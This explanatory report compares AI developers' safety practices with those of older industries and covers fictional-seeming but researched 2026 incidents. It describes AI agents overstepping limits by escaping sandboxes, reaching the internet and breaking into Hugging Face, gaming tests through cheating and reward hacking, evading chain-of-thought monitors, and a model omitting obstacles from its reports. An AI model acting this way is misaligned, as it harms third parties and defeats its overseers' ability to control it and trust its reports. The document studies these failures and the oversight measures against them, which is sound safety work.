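An AI developer also has trouble building up a safety record. To be 95 per cent confident that failures happen less than once in a million tasks, it needs about three million consecutive tasks without one. Airlines can accumulate that many flights on one type of aircraft over many years. A new AI model may behave differently from the last one, and a model also changes during training, so earlier results count for less with each change.

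Developers can run a model millions of times before releasing it, an advantage no airline has with a new aircraft. But some models recognise when they are being tested. A test flight is good evidence about ordinary flights because the aircraft behaves the same way on both. If a model can tell the difference, three million clean results may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for tracking this ability and setting a level at which it blocks the run.

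## How far can AI developers get by improving what they already do?

No single test has to be perfect if a developer runs several different ones, fixes the problems they reveal and tests again. The developer can also apply what it learns from each AI model to the next. If this works well enough, AI developers may not need a new safety model.

### Catching and correcting misaligned models

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, describes such a plan for the first AI systems that match human experts in some important fields. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Staff train a model to be helpful and honest, and audit it several times along the way using many methods in parallel. Some examine the model's internal activity, while others put the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When an audit finds a warning sign,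 staff look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary, change something and train again. They release the model once the audits stop finding problems, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Its tests showed that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and staff partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

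The plan does not require anyone to understand why a model is aligned, meaning why it reliably pursues what its developers intend. No single check is good enough, but the essay predicts that half a dozen good ones would catch any dangerously misaligned model of that generation. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from tests.

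The main weakness, which the essay acknowledges, is that repeated testing selects for models the tests can't catch. A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose each attempt at training produces an aligned model with probability *p*, aligned models always pass, and a misaligned model passes with probability *m*. The chance that a model which passes is misaligned is then

(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

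If the checks miss 1 misaligned model in 100 and half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 1 per cent. If only 1 attempt in 20 produces an aligned model, the chance rises to 16 per cent with the same checks. A developer whose model passes after fifteen failures should therefore trust it much less than one whose model passes at once. The real risk is probably higher, because staff choose each change to remove what the checks detected, which may also increase the share of misaligned models that the checks miss.

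The essay argues that this is tolerable because developers had seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing would have missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because developers would not yet know about a model that had fooled every test. The essay also predicts that the plan will start to fail once AI reasons much better than people, and expresses the hope that earlier systems will have helped to find something better by then.

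Newer models seem to be safer in some respects. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a known problem, though even 100 cases without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3 per cent.

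### Can AI do the improving?

Automation could speed up these corrections considerably. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of designing extra training to reduce ten common failures in small models:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of sticking to the truth |
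| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
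| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but could not see the questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The rules excluded methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities or copied the behaviour of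 a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations. When agents worked on only one benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to others.

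The agents also did better than people, though under more favorable conditions. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so developers could afford to have agents try many methods and people refine the promising ones.

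In an early trial on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the improved version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, so the result probably overstates how well its method works. Anthropic says that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

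The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It is more accurate to call the failures "well-characterized", because the agents need a benchmark to improve on, and nobody has one for a failure that is new or too rare to have been noticed.

### Errors that nobody catches

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automating alignment research could leave a developer confident in a dangerous model even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper distinguishes tasks with a clear right answer, such as a mathematical proof, from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a model is safe involves many tasks of the second kind, including judging what a good result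 on an honesty test implies about how the model will behave when it has real power.

They give several reasons why AI could make errors in such judgements harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers miss. Some mistakes are also unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Many copies of one model can also share the same blind spot.

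Shared errors matter most when someone combines the evidence from several studies. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that a model is dangerous. If they are independent, together they reduce the odds by a factor of 1,024. If they all rely on one wrong assumption about how to read the model's internal activity, they may not reduce the odds at all, and the overall assessment could be badly wrong even though each study was competent.

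Other sciences recover from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, then abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the evidence that a safety assessment was wrong could be a catastrophe.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this division. They chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because it is safer to automate work that does not depend on open-ended human judgement. Their results are therefore good evidence that developers can quickly reduce known, measurable failures, but little evidence that the same methods would find an unknown failure before it caused harm.

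### How long would a tenfold gain last?

Even if each task becomes safer, total harm can rise when AI does more. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Assume that exposure to harm grows in proportion to the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, and that this length doubles every four months. A developer makes each unit of exposure ten times safer, then makes no further progress. Total harm returns to its original level after

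4 × log₂(10) ≈ 13 months

The record of older industries does not support a tenfold limit on safety gains, and the argument does not depend on one. Growth in exposure would offset a hundredfold gain in about 27 months, and the 39-fold gain that airlines made over half a century in 21 months. To keep total harm constant, developers would have to make each unit of exposure eight times safer every year.

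The link between exposure and task length is the weakest part of this argument. Task length measures what AI can do, not how much people use it, and one eight-hour task may be no riskier than eight one-hour tasks. Developers can limit exposure by withholding internet access or requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step. If exposure doubled only every twelve months, the tenfold gain would last 40 months.

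Exposure could also grow faster than task length. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that accidents such as harmful health advice probably increase with the number of users. A more capable model might also do more damage each time it fails.

The illustration shows that a single large improvement is not enough if exposure keeps growing exponentially. Safety has to keep improving as quickly as exposure grows, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. They warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

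### When commitments weaken

Incremental improvement also depends on developers keeping the safeguards they have promised. The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, implied in 2023 that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

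Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strongest security measures were more than any one company could carry out alone.

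Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised regular reports on overall risk that also cover some models it uses only internally. The old policy's commitment to pause was never unconditional, because a footnote contained an escape clause. But the revision turned a future commitment to protect against theft by the most capable governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting.

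Anthropic says a developer that paused alone could leave the least careful companies to set the pace. Amalberti's French surgeon is in a similar position, since he loses patients to less careful colleagues if he insists on waiting. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would be much closer to a change of safety model than to an improvement in Anthropic's own practice.

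Other frameworks tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, found explicit or implicit references to this idea in at least six of thirteen frameworks in October 2025. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

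These conditions are sensible but hard to verify, because a company rarely knows what safeguards a competitor uses internally. Standards could also fall a long way even if a company stays slightly above the least careful developer. Williams and colleagues describe how one careless company could cause the others to relax quickly, or how many small relaxations could add up unnoticed. They remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker precautions by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people. The clauses show that companies reserved the right to relax their safeguards, but they don't show that any company has used it.

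### When safeguards become less effective

A safeguard can also weaken without anyone choosing to relax it. Developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, for signs of bad intentions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one test, telling the model about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less reasoning.

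OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which staff told the model to evade the monitors. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that it could evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

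The trend is still a problem for the bumpers plan, because readable reasoning makes several of its checks more effective, and those checks would all get worse together. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". Astra may well be both better behaved and harder to check, in which case a developer should put less weight on the good behaviour it observes.

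### Are AI companies getting used to danger?

In her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation can gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but by then they had to prove that flying was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing seven people.

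Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies have the conditions for deviance to become normal. Competition discourages caution, and each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer. Safety staff may learn things that never influence release decisions. Companies also largely assess themselves, as Boeing partly did when it certified the 737 MAX.

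The argument explains how capable and honest people could make a bad decision, but gives less indication of how likely that is. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures because investigators had documented them well, and acknowledge that these cases do not show how often such drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation. Yet airlines became far safer over the same decades, so finding these dynamics at an AI company does not show that it is heading for disaster.

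The last condition, "erosion of independent oversight", also fits AI poorly, because AI companies never had a strong outside regulator to lose. And OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the opposite of what happened before the *Challenger* launch.

Barkett and colleagues concede that weaker policies could reflect learning rather than drift, and suggest a way to tell the difference. Revisions should follow new evidence about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are drifting. Anthropic's February revision fits both descriptions, since the company cited ambiguous tests as well as competition. Anthropic also made the change publicly and explained it, whereas Vaughan's engineers hardly noticed their standards slipping. One revision can't show whether companies are learning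 or drifting, but comparing every developer's revisions might.

### Why there is no accident rate

An accident rate would show directly whether AI is becoming safer, as it does for airlines. Calculating one requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, and no public data seems to combine the two across AI developers. Companies describe some incidents but do not routinely publish how many hours their agents ran or what the agents had permission to do. If incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, but someone who sees only the incident count would conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

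Developers have not filled the gap with estimates either. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in early 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or how to estimate it. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure. Williams and colleagues explain that the absolute risk from an AI model is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and have left little evidence. An estimate could still be useful with its uncertainty stated, but developers could not confirm it by counting past AI catastrophes.

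Smaller failures are much easier to count. When Chen and colleagues checked the 1,601 methods that their agents had produced, they found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. This is close to a usable failure rate, because the kind of failure is defined, the number of attempts is known and all of them were checked in the same way. If two models each made about 1,900 attempts at the same tasks and the newer one cheated half as often, researchers would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

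To do the same for AI at work, developers would need to agree on several things:

- **What counts as a failure.** They would have to fix the definition and the levels of severity in advance. Attempts that a safeguard blocked should have their own category, so that a better safeguard does not hide a worse model.
- **How to measure exposure.** Hours of work and numbers of tasks are both possible, but an hour with access to the internet or to a company's code should count separately from an hour of answering questions.
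- **How much the monitors miss.** Staff could plant known failures and see how many the monitors find. If they catch 80 per cent of these, 40 detected failures suggest about 50 in total, provided the real failures are no harder to spot.
- **Who checks the figures.** Without an outside check, a company that looks hard for failures will appear more dangerous than one that barely looks.

Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on American aviation. This would help developers learn from one another, but the reports would not by themselves show how common hazards are. As on the Norwegian railways, a rise in reports could mean more hazards or just more willingness to report them.

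## Did the AI incidents of 2026 start a changeover?

As of early December 2026, the year's AI incidents had not started a changeover. OpenAI changed much of how it trains and tests its models, and it let outside researchers examine work that it used to keep to itself. But AI companies still decide for themselves when a training run starts, stops and resumes. It is also early to judge, because only five months have passed since the best-known incident, and older industries took years to change their safety models after a disaster.

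### The incidents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The main one was an unreleased research model, and many copies of it, called agents, were working on separate tasks. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. They left messages for one another on an internal server, shared what they had discovered and divided up the work. METR, which investigated separately, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 joining the attack on Hugging Face.

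The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But they had read online that the test also checked *how* an agent found the answer, so they kept attacking to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the effort gained them nothing.

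Not every agent took part. Some read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and went no further.

OpenAI could have caught this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' heavy activity crashed the server in early July, the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the server, accidentally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. This resembles the period before the Three Mile Island accident, when nobody passed on the warning from Davis-Besse.

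OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not that of the models in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because staff improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

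Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models had published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its AI hacked into places it should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

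More cases involving OpenAI came out over the autumn. Its agents had hacked an Australian government website (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In early September, OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing such events. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but not for this kind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them, according to Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

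### How much harm did they do?

The known harm is small. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Nobody seems to have been physically injured in any of the incidents.

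The full extent is less certain. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that in some cases the agents had accessed employees' personal data. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, saying the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports an allegation that agents reached foreign government databases containing health information. If that is true, the harm to privacy could be considerably greater than at Hugging Face.

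The figures of 80 and 100 measure different things, since one loss of control can affect several organisations or none. Neither figure gives an accident rate without the number of tests.

The harm is also a poor measure of how much damage the agents could have done. At Hugging Face, they gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers. In the following week, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. They did little damage with this access mostly because they were looking for test answers. If they had been trying to destroy data, they could have done serious damage with the same access.

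### What the companies did, and what lasted

OpenAI locked away the research model and, in August, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources to safety. About a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems moved to security work, according to a single source in *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (Mediafax, 2026).

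That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Four days after restarting that run, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open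 whether they could exploit one with some effort.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The replacement was not clearly safer than the model already on sale. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its scores are somewhat weaker evidence of alignment than GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on the unreleased 6.1, but OpenAI alone decided that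 it was good enough.

Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations, paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and moved staff. It described these steps in a post at the end of August.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August training pause | Over after two weeks; largest run resumed on 28 August | OpenAI |
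| OpenAI's September pause | Over after 11 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | Planned as a pause of several weeks | Anthropic |
| No live internet for models in training | In force | OpenAI |
| Monitoring of reasoning in training and tests of capable models that use tools | In force | OpenAI |
| Control Room, the central stop system | In force | OpenAI |
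| Outside evaluators inside OpenAI | First phase agreed | OpenAI and the evaluators, by contract |
| California's lawsuit | Undecided | A court |

The measures that stopped work were brief, while the lasting ones let it continue under tighter control, as one would expect from a company improving its existing safety model. Some of the lasting measures are substantial. In November, OpenAI said that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, agents could use the internet for days before anyone reacted.

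### Who inspects now?

The largest change is that four outside organisations have agreed to examine OpenAI's work. ITPro describes their tasks. Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the task, they can see unfinished models, source code and training data, and can talk to the staff who did the work.

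There is already some evidence that inspection of this kind is useful. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

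An inspector with legal powers could insist on verifying them before the company resumed work, but the new evaluators cannot. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Both reasons can be legitimate, but a company could also use them to keep an inspector away from its worst problem.

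The closest parallel to OpenAI's evaluators is INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspectorate. But INPO covers every nuclear plant in the country, and insurers and a regulator back it up. OpenAI's evaluators examine one company and can pressure it only by publishing their findings.

### How 2026 measures up to the conditions for a changeover

Amalberti says a changeover requires an event that affects a whole profession and its economy. The incidents partly meet the first condition, because they can't be blamed on one careless company. Anthropic and Meta found the same kind of problem, and OpenAI says in its reply to the lawsuit that every major AI developer has.

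The economic half is not met. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, a figure reported by Reuters. Investors therefore valued the company almost 50% higher after the incidents than before them. Anthropic was about to list its shares. OpenAI had put off its own listing until next year, and it may have been worth more without the incidents. But American nuclear utilities were in a far worse position in 1979, when every reactor owner had reason to fear that another accident would close its plant.

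The companies also face much the same pressures as before. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as beating Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A company that paused for six months would still have to expect to lose customers. The most serious new pressure from outside is California's lawsuit, in which the state seeks damages and a court order to stop the practices it objects to. The lawsuit could matter a lot, because malpractice claims changed anaesthesia without any regulator. But anaesthetists all over the country faced those claims for a decade, whereas California has sued one company.

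Regulators usually force a changeover, and no regulator has done so yet. The agreement the White House organised is not binding. No agency gained the power to refuse a training run, which would be the clearest sign of a changed safety model.

Acceptance by the people doing the work is harder to judge. Mediafax, citing Reuters, reports that five people familiar with the matter described security worries that had reached OpenAI's executives and board. It seems that some employees would welcome stricter rules. OpenAI has also told staff to pause work when they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert, a rule that people could easily get around if they resented it. But California accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, in a lawsuit that OpenAI disputes as a whole. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts how most of the staff feel.

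Finally, an industry going through a changeover loses some of its freedom over a long adjustment. OpenAI has kept the freedom to decide what to build, though it gave up some convenience, notably live internet access in training, and says its security work delayed research at significant cost.

Five months may be too short a period to support a firm conclusion. Piper Alpha exploded on 6 July 1988, at almost the same point in the year as the break-in at Hugging Face. In December 1988 the Department of Energy was still in charge of safety in the North Sea, and Lord Cullen's report was almost two years away. Anyone applying the standards used here would have concluded then that Piper Alpha had not started a changeover either.

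The British government had appointed a judge to find out what happened and recommend changes, but the main public account of the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI itself, along with a report by METR and Redwood that relied on OpenAI's cooperation. California's lawsuit may produce more evidence, though the state says OpenAI has stonewalled its investigation. A trial would decide whether OpenAI broke the law, which is a narrower question than how AI companies should manage risk.

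### Do warning shots work?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. People who worry about AI catastrophes have argued for years about whether incidents like this help.

The hopeful view is that most people care about the danger but have not been paying attention to it. If so, an incident that does little harm can still be useful because it draws their attention. The events of 2026 offer some support for this view. A break-in that injured nobody was followed by a lawsuit from the largest American state, the placement of outside evaluators inside OpenAI, and two training pauses. Any of these would have been hard to get in 2025 by describing a hypothetical escape.

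A second group replies that an event persuades only people who already have a way to interpret it. People who believe that AI might slip out of human control will see the July agents as an early example, while those who think of AI as ordinary software will see a badly secured test server and want better security. Both can accept every fact in OpenAI's report. Campaigners in this second group conclude that they have to explain the risk before an incident, because explaining it is slow and nobody will have time in the weeks when people are paying attention.

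This fits the history of older industries, where disasters led to reform mainly when specialists had a proposal ready. But surprise also changes minds, and people with no view about AI agents may have formed one when they read that hundreds of agents had organised an attack.

People can also get used to incidents that arrive gradually. The Hugging Face incident was sudden and clearly the work of AI, which should make it a more effective warning. But by November the public had also heard about incidents involving a German wiki, Australian government sites and dozens of unnamed organisations. Each new case adds to the evidence of a general problem but is less surprising than the one before.

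Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, is sceptical for other reasons. He thinks near misses hardly affect politics because they are useful in presentations but rarely make national headlines. The events of 2026 are some evidence against this. He could answer that the Hugging Face incident was a real break-in rather than a near miss, but it made headlines even though it did little harm.

His better argument is that a shock can produce the wrong response. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built to stop the kind of attack Germany had made in the First World War. In 1940 the Germans went around it through the Ardennes. An AI-assisted cyberattack might likewise lead a government to regulate the security of power stations but do nothing about the AI models.

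Some of OpenAI's response fits this pattern. Cutting off internet access and strengthening the sandboxes protect well against another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but much less against a model that has legitimate access inside the company and misleads its developers. OpenAI's training changes are broader, since it now rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

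A shock can even increase demand for more capable AI, because attacks by AI give people a reason to want AI that can defend against them. On its *Safety* news page, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, on 5 November, and Control Room four days later. Both are reasonable responses to the same danger, but only Control Room makes AI development easier to stop.

Leicht also expects the first big shock to matter most. Once politicians have taken positions and passed laws, he thinks a second shock will move them less, even if it is more relevant. The history of British offshore oil partly supports his view. The weak arrangements that followed the *Sea Gem* disaster lasted until Piper Alpha, but were then overturned. A bad first response can therefore be corrected if there is time for a second disaster and a long inquiry.

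That condition is what worries people who reject waiting altogether. If an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, the first real disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Suppose that smaller disasters happen *k* times as often as one with no survivors, that all of them occur independently at constant rates, and that a fraction *r* of the smaller ones lead at once to fully effective reform. The chance that the disaster with no survivors comes before the reform is

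1 / (1 + *rk*)

If smaller disasters are ten times as common as ones with no survivors, and every smaller disaster leads to reform, the chance that a disaster with no survivors comes before reform is 9 per cent. Two of the eight disasters compared earlier led to a changeover, and if *r*, the share that lead to reform, is a quarter, the chance rises to 29 per cent. If *r* is 1 in 20, it is 67 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative. They assume that a disaster with no survivors will eventually happen if nothing changes, so someone who thinks AI cannot kill everyone is right to ignore them. The formula also leaves out the years that reform takes, so it understates the danger of waiting.

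Some people are optimistic because the same danger might make politicians act before a disaster, as they would against a threatened invasion, if they come to believe that AI could kill them too. In other industries, politicians could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake. Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for acting early, but a poor one for restraint. Governments understood the power of these weapons before anyone had exploded one, and the first governments to understand it tried to build the bomb before their enemies did.

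## What could change the safety model of AI developers without a disaster?

If no disaster forces AI developers to change their safety model, something else has to make the change worthwhile for them. People have proposed outside audits, an inspectorate run by the industry, agreements to slow down, new laws, government control of releases, and insurance. Most of these would make developers more careful or more open, but only some would give outsiders the power to stop a company's work, which would be the clearest sign that its safety model had changed.

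### Outside auditing

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check AI companies' safety and security claims against confidential evidence. Auditors would examine models, training processes and records of decisions, interview staff, and publish their conclusions. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model that passes its tests can still do harm if the company secures it poorly.

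The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditors have to take on trust. At level 1, they rely heavily on what the company tells them, and this was the best that anyone was doing in early 2026. At level 2, they see more confidential material and assess risks across the company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, auditors are therefore better at finding honest mistakes than at detecting deception by the company.

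The four organisations that have agreed to examine OpenAI's work get much of the access that level 2 requires. But each has a narrow task, so together they probably do not reach that level.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. The paper suggests a non-profit body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. The AI industry could adopt the idea without a scandal of its own, although Congress created the US body in 2002, only after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals.

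A developer with a weak safety framework can pass a strict audit every year if the auditor checks only whether it follows that framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), separates the question of whether a developer follows its framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let private auditors help with the first question but would always leave the second to the government.

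Auditors also need records. Anna August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record of it, because no rule required one. August wants compulsory audits of test environments as well as released products. Such an audit could have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

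Audits leave the decisions with the company, which could still release a model after a bad audit unless a customer, an insurer or a law attached consequences to the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits of the AI they buy. Governments could do this without waiting for a disaster, and it could matter to companies that want defence and health contracts.

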